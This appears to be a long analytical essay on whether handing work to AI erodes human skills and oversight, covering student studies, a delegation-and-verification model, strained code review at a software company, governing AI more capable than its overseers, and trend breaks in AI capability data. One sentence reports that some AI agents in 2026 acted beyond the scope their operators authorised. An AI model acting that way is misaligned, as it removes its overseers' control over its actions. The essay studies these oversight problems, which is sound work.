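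Adding a group that gets worked solutions would be the most revealing. A student who copies the answer from the back of the book skips the same reasoning as one who copies it from a chatbot. If the two groups do equally badly, the harm comes from receiving finished answers, which is a problem teachers have had for centuries. Maier and colleagues cite studies of older computer tutors that point in this direction. Students who kept asking for hints until the program revealed the answer tended to learn less. If the chatbot group does worse, the cause would be something about AI itself, perhaps that it answers follow-up questions or makes students feel they have understood.

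Half of each group should learn the skill before getting the tool, and the other half should have the tool from the start. The test should also score the parts of the task separately, because a calculator might weaken multiplication but not the ability to set up an equation, while a chatbot might weaken both. An average mathematics score would hide this difference, which is what the disputed claim is about. Finally, the researchers should test students on tasks very different from the training, such as planning a journey or finding the flaw in a newspaper article. Otherwise, they can't tell whether students have lost one kind of algebra or become worse at reasoning.

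Researchers would also have to record how people used each tool, not just whether they had it. Bastani's tutor and the unrestricted chatbot used the same technology but had different effects. Comparing students who used calculators under careful supervision with students who could use a chatbot to finish their homework would mostly measure the effect of supervision.

### More skills at risk, or a different kind of loss

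The existing studies provide stronger evidence that language models put a wider range of skills at risk than that people lose those skills in a new way. Less practice produces less skill, whether a fourth grader uses a calculator, a pilot watches a screen or a student pastes a word problem into a language model. Language models extend this effect to skills that no earlier tool could exercise for people, including some that people use in almost everything they do. How much skill people lose still depends on how they use the model, as it did with calculators.

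Handing over reasoning would differ in kind only if an old safeguard had stopped working, and schools offer a plausible example. When pupils got calculators, teachers could still ask them to show their working. The written steps proved that a pupil had found the equation, even if a machine had done the sums, but a chatbot can write those steps too. In the ALEKS records, success on word problems rose in unsupervised tests while it fell in supervised ones, which suggests how misleading unsupervised work can be. Software that uses students' answers to decide what to teach next may then move them on from topics they haven't learned.

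The safeguard was never perfect, since pupils could always copy from a friend or parent, and supervised exams are an old substitute for it. Rismanchian and colleagues found that the change in response times disappeared under supervision. They warn that universal supervision would be expensive and would burden the poorest colleges most. They would prefer more problems that students can't paste into a chatbot, though they expect such problems to become rarer as AI systems get better at reading graphs and operating a browser. Unsupervised homework may now be weaker evidence of learning or no evidence at all, depending on how many students copy, which the studies haven't measured directly.

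Losing the ability to reason might also be harder to notice than losing the ability to do arithmetic. A driver whose GPS fails in a strange town soon knows that she can't find her way. According to Maier and colleagues, the students in Bastani's study did not realise that they had learned less. Someone who can no longer judge arguments well may lack the skill needed to notice the problem, and a fluent chatbot can make him feel better informed than before. That would be more serious than forgetting procedures. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out whether this happens, but the only one of these AI studies that spans several years compares successive groups of students.

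## Whether people can still check the work and take it back

Losing a skill is less dangerous if somebody else can find the delegate's mistakes and do the work another way. Few patients can judge a surgeon's plan, but another surgeon can, and can take over if necessary. Supporters of the continuity view expect people to remain able to check AI's work and take it over. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, for instance, software engineers remain in charge because they test what a coding agent produces and can repair it. Supporters of the regime-shift view doubt that this will last, and expect people to stay formally responsible for work that nobody has the time or understanding to check.

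Delegation remains ordinary as long as the delegator, or someone acting for her, can both find errors and take back the task if the delegate does it badly, and neither is so difficult or expensive that people give up trying.

### Why a worker might stop checking

Employers often assume that employees will check an AI system's work because they have to answer for it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, worked out when a rational employee would check it.

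In their model, a worker chooses what share of her tasks to delegate, *d*, and how much effort to put into checking the AI's answers, *s*. Both run from 0 to 1. Her chance of noticing an error is φ(*s*), which rises with effort, but by less and less. When she notices one, she throws the answer away and does the task herself. If she succeeds on a share *w* of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds on a share *a*, then

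success = (1 − *d*)*w* + *d*[*a* + (1 − *a*)φ(*s*)*w*]

The last term covers the tasks that the AI got wrong and she then put right. Her costs are

cost = (1 − *d*)*C* + *d*[*k* + *v*(*s*) + (1 − *a*)φ(*s*)*C*]

where *C* is the effort of doing a task by hand, *k* is what the AI costs her, and *v*(*s*) is the effort of checking. She chooses *d* and *s* to get the most from her successes after subtracting her failures and costs.

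Suppose an insurance claims assessor can barely detect an AI's errors. She gains 8 points for a correct decision and loses 6 for a wrong one. By hand she gets 75 per cent of claims right, but the effort subtracts 1.35 points per claim. Using the AI subtracts nothing. Working by hand is then worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.35 = 3.15 points per claim. If the AI gets 65 per cent of claims right, delegating without checks is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.10, so she does every claim herself. If it gets 66 per cent right, delegating is worth 3.24, so she delegates every claim. An improvement of one percentage point in the AI's accuracy therefore lowers her share of correct decisions from 75 to 66 per cent.

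She doesn't check because the effort would outweigh the expected benefit. Suppose a full check took 1 unit of effort per claim and revealed one AI error in six. With the AI wrong on 34 per cent of claims, she would catch an error on fewer than 6 per cent of them. Each catch would be worth 9.15 to her, since she would then have a 75 per cent chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, for an effort of 1.35. Checking would therefore bring in about 0.52 per claim for an effort of 1. Lighter checks would also take more effort than they were worth.

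Her choice jumps because each claim she delegates changes her payoff by the same amount. With the 65 per cent system, she gets 3.15 if she does all her claims by hand and 3.10 if she delegates them all. Delegating half would give her the average of the two, which is worse than doing them all by hand. A mixture can never beat the better of the two options, so she switches completely as soon as the other option becomes better.

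Workers who are better at checking behave differently. The table keeps the other numbers the same and varies only the share of AI errors that a worker would find with full effort.

| AI errors that full effort would reveal | Best choice if the AI is right 65% of the time | Best choice if it is right 66% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | Works by hand, 75% correct | Delegates without checks, 66% correct |
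| 30% | Delegates with light checks, 69% correct | Delegates with light checks, 69% correct |
| 50% | Delegates with thorough checks, 77% correct | Delegates with thorough checks, 77% correct |

The good checker gets more claims right with the AI than by hand. The middling checker gets fewer right, but she is still better off because she saves effort. With the 65 per cent system, she would have kept working by hand if she had been slightly worse at checking. Some training in checking AI output could therefore lower the quality of a person's work, by making delegation just attractive enough for them to choose it.

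The insurer has more at stake than these workers do, so their choices can harm it even though they are neither lazy nor misinformed. In Huang and colleagues' example, the insurer gains 14 from a correct decision, loses 12 from a wrong one, and bears only 30 per cent of the worker's effort cost. When the poor checker starts delegating, her payoff rises by 0.09 per claim, while the insurer's falls from about 7.10 to 5.16.

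With this worker, the insurer would do better than before once the AI was right more than about 73 per cent of the time. The harm occurs only while the AI is accurate enough to tempt the worker to rely on it but too inaccurate to benefit the insurer. A system that improves quickly may not stay in that range for long, but employers may give a better system harder claims, which would lower its accuracy again.

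### One worker and a whole workforce

A jump in one person's behaviour needn't produce a jump in a company's. Suppose 1,000 poor checkers differ only in how much effort a claim takes them, with values spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5. Each person switches to delegating all at once, and those who find the work most tiring switch first. When the AI's accuracy rises from 65 to 66 per cent, only about 70 of the 1,000 switch, and about 70 more switch at the next percentage point, so the total rises smoothly.

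Huang and colleagues tested several other ways of softening the jump. If friction grows as a worker hands over more of the work, she may delegate only some of it. With the friction they assume, the poor checker would delegate 45 per cent of her claims to the system that is 66 per cent accurate, and all of them once its accuracy reached about 67 per cent. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also blurs the boundaries. In both cases some workers still delegate more than is good for their employer, so that result is more robust than the jump.

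A whole company would change suddenly only if its workers had similar thresholds or influenced one another. A manager might see that a few people who delegate are finishing twice as many claims, and raise everyone's target. Beliefs about a system's accuracy could also spread. Someone who thinks a system is right 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 65 per cent, will delegate to it, and a persuasive demonstration could give a whole department that impression in an afternoon.

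The model also applies to human assistants. Its two formulas don't require the delegate to be a machine, so a junior colleague who is right 66 per cent of the time and is paid from another budget would tempt the claims handler just as much. The Ming emperors who approved their secretaries' drafts faced a similar choice. But an assistant needs instructions and some tact, and if that cost the claims handler even 0.10 per claim, she would go back to doing the work herself. The temptation to delegate is old, but AI makes delegating easier and available to people who never had an assistant. This supports the continuity view's account of what is happening, but not its optimism about the results.

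Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using a study in which 33 clinicians read chest X-rays with and without AI. They analyse 38 cases read by one clinician, counting a case as a success only if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts'. The clinician succeeded on 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded on 14. They estimate that the clinician caught only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. They don't present this as a test of the model, and it would be a poor one, because they left out cases where a clinician overrode a correct AI answer, which the model doesn't allow for. The clinician also took longer with the AI than alone, and the saving in effort appears only after they subtract an estimate of the time spent entering answers.

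### When a worker can't simply switch back

In the model, the claims handler would return to working by hand as soon as the AI's accuracy fell back to 65 per cent, so she can cross the threshold in both directions. Hysteresis, where she would keep delegating even after accuracy fell that far, requires something to change while she delegates, such as learning or deskilling, which Huang and colleagues leave out.

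Suppose that after a year of delegating she gets only 72 per cent of claims right by hand. Manual work is then worth 2.73 to her instead of 3.15. She began to delegate when the AI's accuracy passed about 65.4 per cent, but she will now stop only if it drops below about 62.4 per cent. If its accuracy is between those figures, whether she delegates depends on whether she was already delegating.

Losing the skill to check could do more damage. The good checker with the 66 per cent system gets 77 per cent of claims right. If she gets so out of practice that full effort reveals only one error in six, she will stop checking and her success will fall to 66 per cent, though the AI hasn't changed. Putting back last year's software won't help, because she needs practice. These figures are invented, and the studies of pilots, doctors and students don't measure how fast people lose or recover the ability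 to find an AI's mistakes.

Workers may also lose the time to do the job by hand. One version of Huang and colleagues' model gives each worker a fixed budget of time and attention. If the claims handler's budget is 0.6 per claim and a claim takes 1.35, she can do at most 44 per cent of them herself. An employer who sets targets on the assumption that everyone uses AI can create this shortage of time even if workers keep their skills. Lower targets would reverse it, but a single worker can't lower them.

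### Review capacity in software

Programmers have long checked one another's work through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can read, comment on, and approve before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

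When the company reached its target in the tenth month, it was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025 but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

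If the percentages and the volumes share a baseline, humans reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Human reviews were also less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with one fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without comment, but a reviewer with twice as many pull requests has less time to read each one carefully.

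As far as He and colleagues could measure, this did little harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared had never caught much. Neither measure would detect a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that works but will be hard to change in five years. He and colleagues claim only that their findings are evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

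This is one company, and an unusually favourable one for AI, with no limit on what its engineers could spend on the tools. Open-source projects show similar strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and these were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true of work done without AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that output in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human checking long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

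*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes names for three stages of this process. Software work is assisted when a human writes each change or reads it closely. It is delegated when an AI agent writes the changes but people still read them all, which limits output to what they can read. It is superseded when the agent produces more than people can read, or when reviewers can no longer judge a change even after reading it. By this definition, an agent no smarter than its reviewers can supersede them by being fast. Wiener made the same point about machines in 1960.

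The company that He and colleagues studied fits the superseded stage in one respect, since people no longer read every change. But even before the mandate, 11 per cent of changes went without human review, so the boundary between the stages is less clear in practice than in the definition.

Gholinejad also offers a simple model of what happens at the boundary. Developers make *r* changes a week, people can read *c* of them, and a share *q* of changes rest on project knowledge that has gone out of date, such as an old agreement with another team. A reader catches such a change with probability *h*. The number that escape each week is

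*rq*[1 − *h* × min(1, *c*/*r*)]

With Gholinejad's illustrative values, about 23 per cent of changes rest on outdated knowledge (*q*), and people catch 80 per cent of the ones they read (*h*). If people can read 100 changes a week and agents make 100, between 4 and 5 changes that rest on outdated knowledge escape review. At 200 a week about 27 escape, and at 300 about 50. Only some of these will be wrong, because a record can still be right after its source has changed. Beyond 100 a week, each extra change adds five times as many escapes as a change within the limit, because nobody has time to read it.

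Past the limit, escapes rise faster as output grows, but they don't jump, and cutting output back to 100 a week would restore the old rate. The model therefore has no hysteresis and no threshold shift like those in shallow lakes. It is also only a model. Gholinejad presents it alongside his own tool for checking every change automatically, and reports no measured effect of that tool. Automatic checks remove the limit on reading, and the company's AI reviewers cover more changes than its people do. Whether they can substitute for human reviewers depends partly on how correlated their errors are with those of the system that wrote the code.

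### Overseeing a delegate who knows more

People have long overseen experts who know more than they do. A legislature that doesn't know how much of a pesticide is safe can set up an agency to decide, and a court can review the agency's decision even if none of the judges is a chemist. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for lessons on letting AI systems help write the rules for AI. Overseeing agencies involves two problems that are also familiar from AI. Agencies know more than the bodies that oversee them, and they sometimes drift from their purpose or come under the influence of the industries they regulate.

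Administrative law controls agencies partly by limiting their mandate. Congress has to give an agency an intelligible principle to follow, and must speak very clearly if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. The agency must also follow a procedure: consider the evidence on record, respond to public comments, and give the reasons it actually had when it decided. Courts can then take a "hard look" at how it reached the decision. In 1983 the US Supreme Court rejected the road safety agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. It ruled that the agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags, which the judges could tell without knowing how to design one.

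Decision theory also gives some support to limited mandates. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that willingness to delegate every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement in values and complete trust in the delegate's judgement. Complete trust means that whenever you learn that the delegate expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, you come to expect that too. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. For example, people sensibly use a financial adviser whose fees they dislike, because the adviser's knowledge helps them more than the conflict of interest harms them. Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable delegate may face decisions its principal would not have faced, for instance by entering negotiations that she would never have started. A mandate therefore has to limit what the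 delegate can do as well as which questions it may answer. In 2026 some AI agents acted outside the scope their operators had authorised, so written limits need technical limits to enforce them.

Requiring reasons may work less well on AI systems than on agencies. An agency's record contains test results, memos and objections from many people over many months, and faking it would take a conspiracy. A language model can write a plausible justification for either side of a decision in seconds, and the justification may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to inspect a system's internal workings or monitor its reasoning, which would let overseers see more of how it makes decisions than they have ever been able to see with officials. He calls his analysis preliminary and says administrative law fits many of AI's problems badly.

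Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the comparison between AI and government agencies fails if the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseers becomes large enough. A legislature can monitor a central bank, judge its performance and take back its powers because the people in both institutions think in broadly the same way. Theories of good government take this similarity for granted because it has always existed. A system that understood its overseers far better than they understood it would reverse the relationship.

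Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent system with limited governing powers against six requirements, including accountability, the possibility of correction, and limits on scope. The system fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. The other two would leave citizens unable to follow the reasons for decisions that bind them, and subject to a power that could interfere with them at will, even if it never did. The checks on the system would also fail together. When an agency makes an ordinary mistake, an auditor may catch what a court missed. But if neither can follow the agency's reasoning, adding a parliamentary committee won't help, because it would need to understand that reasoning too.

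This argument is about a system that doesn't exist yet, and even if it did, the argument wouldn't apply equally to every task. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with a pencil. Software can likewise check a formal mathematical proof, however brilliant its author. A pension reform can't be checked this way, since its results take decades to appear and people will disagree about what caused them. Rost's objection is strongest for such decisions, where the results come too late and an overseer has to rely on understanding the reasoning. For tasks with answers that are easier to check, the lesson from agencies can hold despite a large gap in ability.

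### Taking the work back

A right to take a task back from an AI system is of little use unless someone can still do the task. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) includes the ability to refuse and revise among five capacities that people need even if AI performs every task perfectly. People can't really refuse if opting out leads to long delays or worse service, and refusing achieves nothing if nobody can rebuild the old practice. Yao calls the gradual loss of such capacities "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from deskilling. For example, a hospital might still have specialists who can read scans unaided and a formal complaints procedure, but nobody in a position to question why it uses the software as it does.

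Yao suggests that the loss reinforces itself, because "each successful delegation can remove another occasion for learning how to govern delegation". Feedback of this kind produces hysteresis in lakes. Yao's argument is conceptual, though, with no measurements of how quickly this happens. Institutions also notice and repair some losses, as the US Naval Academy did when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars.

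The software company could restore its former standard of review, but it would have to give up roughly half of its pull requests. It has 50% more reviewers than in early 2025, and if each went back to the old workload, they could handle only about half of the present output. Cutting output that much would be unattractive even if the company's staff had lost no skills, particularly if competitors didn't do the same.

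A company that switched its agents off would also still have the code that nobody read. By April 2026, almost a third of pull requests had no human review, and those changes stay in the product when the pace slows, with later work built on them. Phosphorus in a lake's mud can go on feeding algae after farmers stop polluting the water, and unread code might likewise go on causing faults that nobody knows how to trace. The company's engineers would be returning to manual work on a program they understood less well than the old one. He and colleagues didn't measure how well the engineers understood the code, so hysteresis could arise this way, but there is no evidence yet that it has.

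Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that human researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models do, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a remedy. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, and the people responsible for it would have to explain its design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices, without an AI system answering for them. Nobody would have to know everything, but each important aspect would need at least one person who understood it well enough. A failed audit would halt any release that depended on the work until the team had fixed the gap. If an expert on an important system left, anyone building on it would have about two months to re-establish what she knew.

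The audits would sample the work, because people can't read all of it. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. No company has tried the scheme, and a team could understand its work perfectly and still miss a fault in it. But the audits would address the problem in Huang and colleagues' model, where employers reward results and can't see whether anyone checked. In one version of the model, a small payment for observable checking led more workers to check and fewer to delegate in ways that harmed their employer.

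An audit of understanding still wouldn't show whether a team could do the work without AI. To find out, a company could withdraw the tools from a few randomly chosen teams for long enough that the initial confusion passed. It could then compare their output and error rates with their own records from before they had AI. If the teams returned to their old level within a week or two, the change would have been reversible. If they were still well below it after several months, on work of similar difficulty, the company would have found hysteresis, and would know roughly what it would cost to keep some people in practice.

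## Whether the measured trends show a break

Hardly any employers have removed their AI tools to test whether staff could manage without them, so claims that a regime shift has begun rest mostly on trends. A trend can show a structural break, but not hysteresis or a failed safeguard. The available trends also measure different things, and a sudden improvement in AI capabilities need not cause a sudden change in how much work people delegate, how many firms use AI, or how much people produce.

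### How a chart can create or hide a break

To test for a break at a chosen date, an analyst can fit

y = α + βt + D(γ + δt)

where y is the measure, t is the time since that date (negative before it), and D is 0 before the date and 1 after it. Here γ is a sudden jump and δ is a change in slope. If both are zero, one straight line fits the whole period. Suppose 24 AI models leave a total squared error of 100 around one line and 70 around two. The usual test statistic is ((100 − 70)/2) / (70/20), or about 4.3. If the analyst picked the date in advance, a value above about 3.5 would be surprising without a real break. If she tried every date and kept the best one, she would need a value nearer 6.

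The choice of scale matters too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task they can complete, based on how long each task takes a person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50 per cent success rate. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

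On a linear scale, the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is about 150 times as large as the step from ChatGPT to GPT-4, so the chart looks flat for years and then rises steeply. Steady doubling would produce the same shape. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling covers the same distance, so steady doubling appears as a straight line that bends only if the doubling time changes.

The size of the apparent break depends on the chart's start date. A rough calculation from these figures gives a doubling time of about 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1 and about 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a chart that starts with GPT-4 shows growth almost twice as fast after o1. If the chart starts with ChatGPT in November 2022, the doubling time up to o1 is only about 4 months, and most of the break disappears. The recent rate is also uncertain because the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66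 hours, which would put the doubling time since o1 between about 2 and 5 months. Understanding AI warns that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

Unlike task length, general ability has no natural unit, as the essay *General capability* points out. Suppose a model gains one unit a year on a common statistical scale of ability. Its chance of outscoring a fixed rival on a maths test might then go from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent. Progress is steady on the ability scale but slows from 23 points a year to 15 in percentages, and neither measure is wrong. A smooth change of scale can't put a sharp corner into a straight line, but with a few dozen noisy data points it is hard to tell a corner from a gentle curve.

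The growth rate of a total can also rise when none of its parts is growing any faster than before. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. For instance, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

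### What AI systems can do

The best evidence of a break in capability comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one index. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent, a change which it dated to October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers were also relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

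This analysis assumed that progress had a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. It also warns against relying on its estimates from before 2023. A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), dealt with the first problem by comparing eight kinds of trend, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so the researchers judged each trend by its predictions. They fitted the trend to the early AI models, measured how far it missed the results of the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

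Progress sped up on three of the four measures tested: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined score for mathematics. The best predictor across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This is better evidence of a break than a date picked from the chart, because developers' adoption of new training methods gave an independent reason to expect a change at that point. However, the three results are not fully independent, since all three measures cover programming and mathematics and test many of the same models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well.

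The fourth measure, an index from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. But it adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. Programming and mathematics are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to check, such as negotiating a lease or comforting a patient.

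AI progress as measured by the index seems to have shifted from one steady rate to a faster one, without accelerating further. Epoch AI describes the best score as rising in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The recent values in METR's series are less reliable than the earlier ones. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. When it published a revised set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. In an earlier check, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported a doubling time of about seven months on METR's own tasks, but less than three months on a separate set of real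 programming problems with estimated human times.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing from the series about the automation of real work. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and carry little penalty for mistakes. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job, but weaker reasons to doubt a break. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. To create a false break, the error would have to grow with task length, which is possible here because most of the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured times.

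### AI research at one company

A second break may have begun in late 2025, but most of the evidence for it is not public. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewed its employees and analysed internal data, including scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

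That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. The start date is also a problem, because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, a warning from METR reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, as thezvi concedes, but he thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule that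 out.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of that share. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI help, instead of twice. METR also heard that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, although it saw signs that this would soon change.

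Employees gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's time saving doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

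Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considered what an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies about research. Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each took half of the researchers' time before AI. Even if code then took no time to write, they could do only twice as much of the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means that either this assumption is wrong or much of the extra code adds little. For example, researchers might test many more ideas in code without finding good ones more often.

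In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated these data to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, but the date depends heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line from 1 per cent in February through 26 per cent in August reaches 50 per cent in February 2027, whereas an S-shaped adoption curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. Six months of data are not enough to tell which curve is right, and the models' standard for what counts as leading may also change over time.

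Outsiders can't check much of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers, and that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which makes exaggeration for publicity a less likely explanation but doesn't make up for the redacted evidence.

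### How much work people hand over

AI systems could become much more capable without people delegating more to them. Anthropic's Economic Index is one of the few series that measures delegation directly. It sorts samples of conversations with Claude by how the person and the model share the work. A conversation counts as directive when the person hands over a whole task with little further discussion. The directive share rose quickly from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 39 per cent that August, then fell back to about 32 per cent by November.

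The fall doesn't prove that people became more cautious. These figures come from Anthropic's chat product, and people who like to hand over whole tasks may have moved to coding agents. The remaining chats would then show less delegation even if everyone was delegating more. The mix of users and tasks was changing throughout, which could also explain the earlier rise. To detect a break in delegation, researchers would have to follow the same people across every AI product they use.

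*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much work people could delegate to AI agents. Two language models rated 18,796 descriptions of work tasks on a four-level scale: the agent has no useful role, it assists a person who still does the task, it carries out large parts while a person does or checks the rest, or it does everything except assign the task and accept the result. The study weighted these ratings by employment in 146 countries. As of October 2026, 35.2 per cent of working time went on tasks that people could delegate at least in part, but only 2.5 per cent went on tasks they could delegate fully. Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

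This estimate covers one point in time, so it can't show a break. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also stress that it is an upper limit on delegation, because it ignores cost, law and whether anyone wants to delegate. Their checks show that repeating the study with a different model or prompt could easily produce a false break. One of the two models put the world figure at 35.3 per cent and the other at 51.4, and the published rule takes the lower rating when they disagree. Telling the stricter model that it was a coding agent with tools raised the share of tasks it rated at least partly delegable from 37.6 to 56.8 per cent in a validation sample. If next year's study used a more lenient model, delegability might seem to jump by 16 points even though no AI agent had improved.

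The ratings do indicate which jobs are affected. Occupations with many delegable tasks are mostly those that earlier studies had classed as exposed to chatbots (a correlation of 0.93), so AI agents have not so far exposed a new part of the labour market to AI. But these occupations tend to score low on an older measure of exposure to robots (a correlation of −0.74). Robots seemed likely to take over physical work, whereas AI agents can do most for managers, professionals and clerks.

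### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys suggest that individuals adopted generative AI unusually fast. Margondai and colleagues cite a national survey in which 39.4 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who had adopted personal computers three years after their introduction. By late 2025, 21 per cent of American workers did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16 per cent a year earlier.

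The comparison with computers is biased in AI's favor, because a family that wanted a computer in the early 1980s had to spend a large sum, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. The survey also counts people who asked only one question as users. Use at work grew by five percentage points a year, which is substantial, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether growth has sped up.

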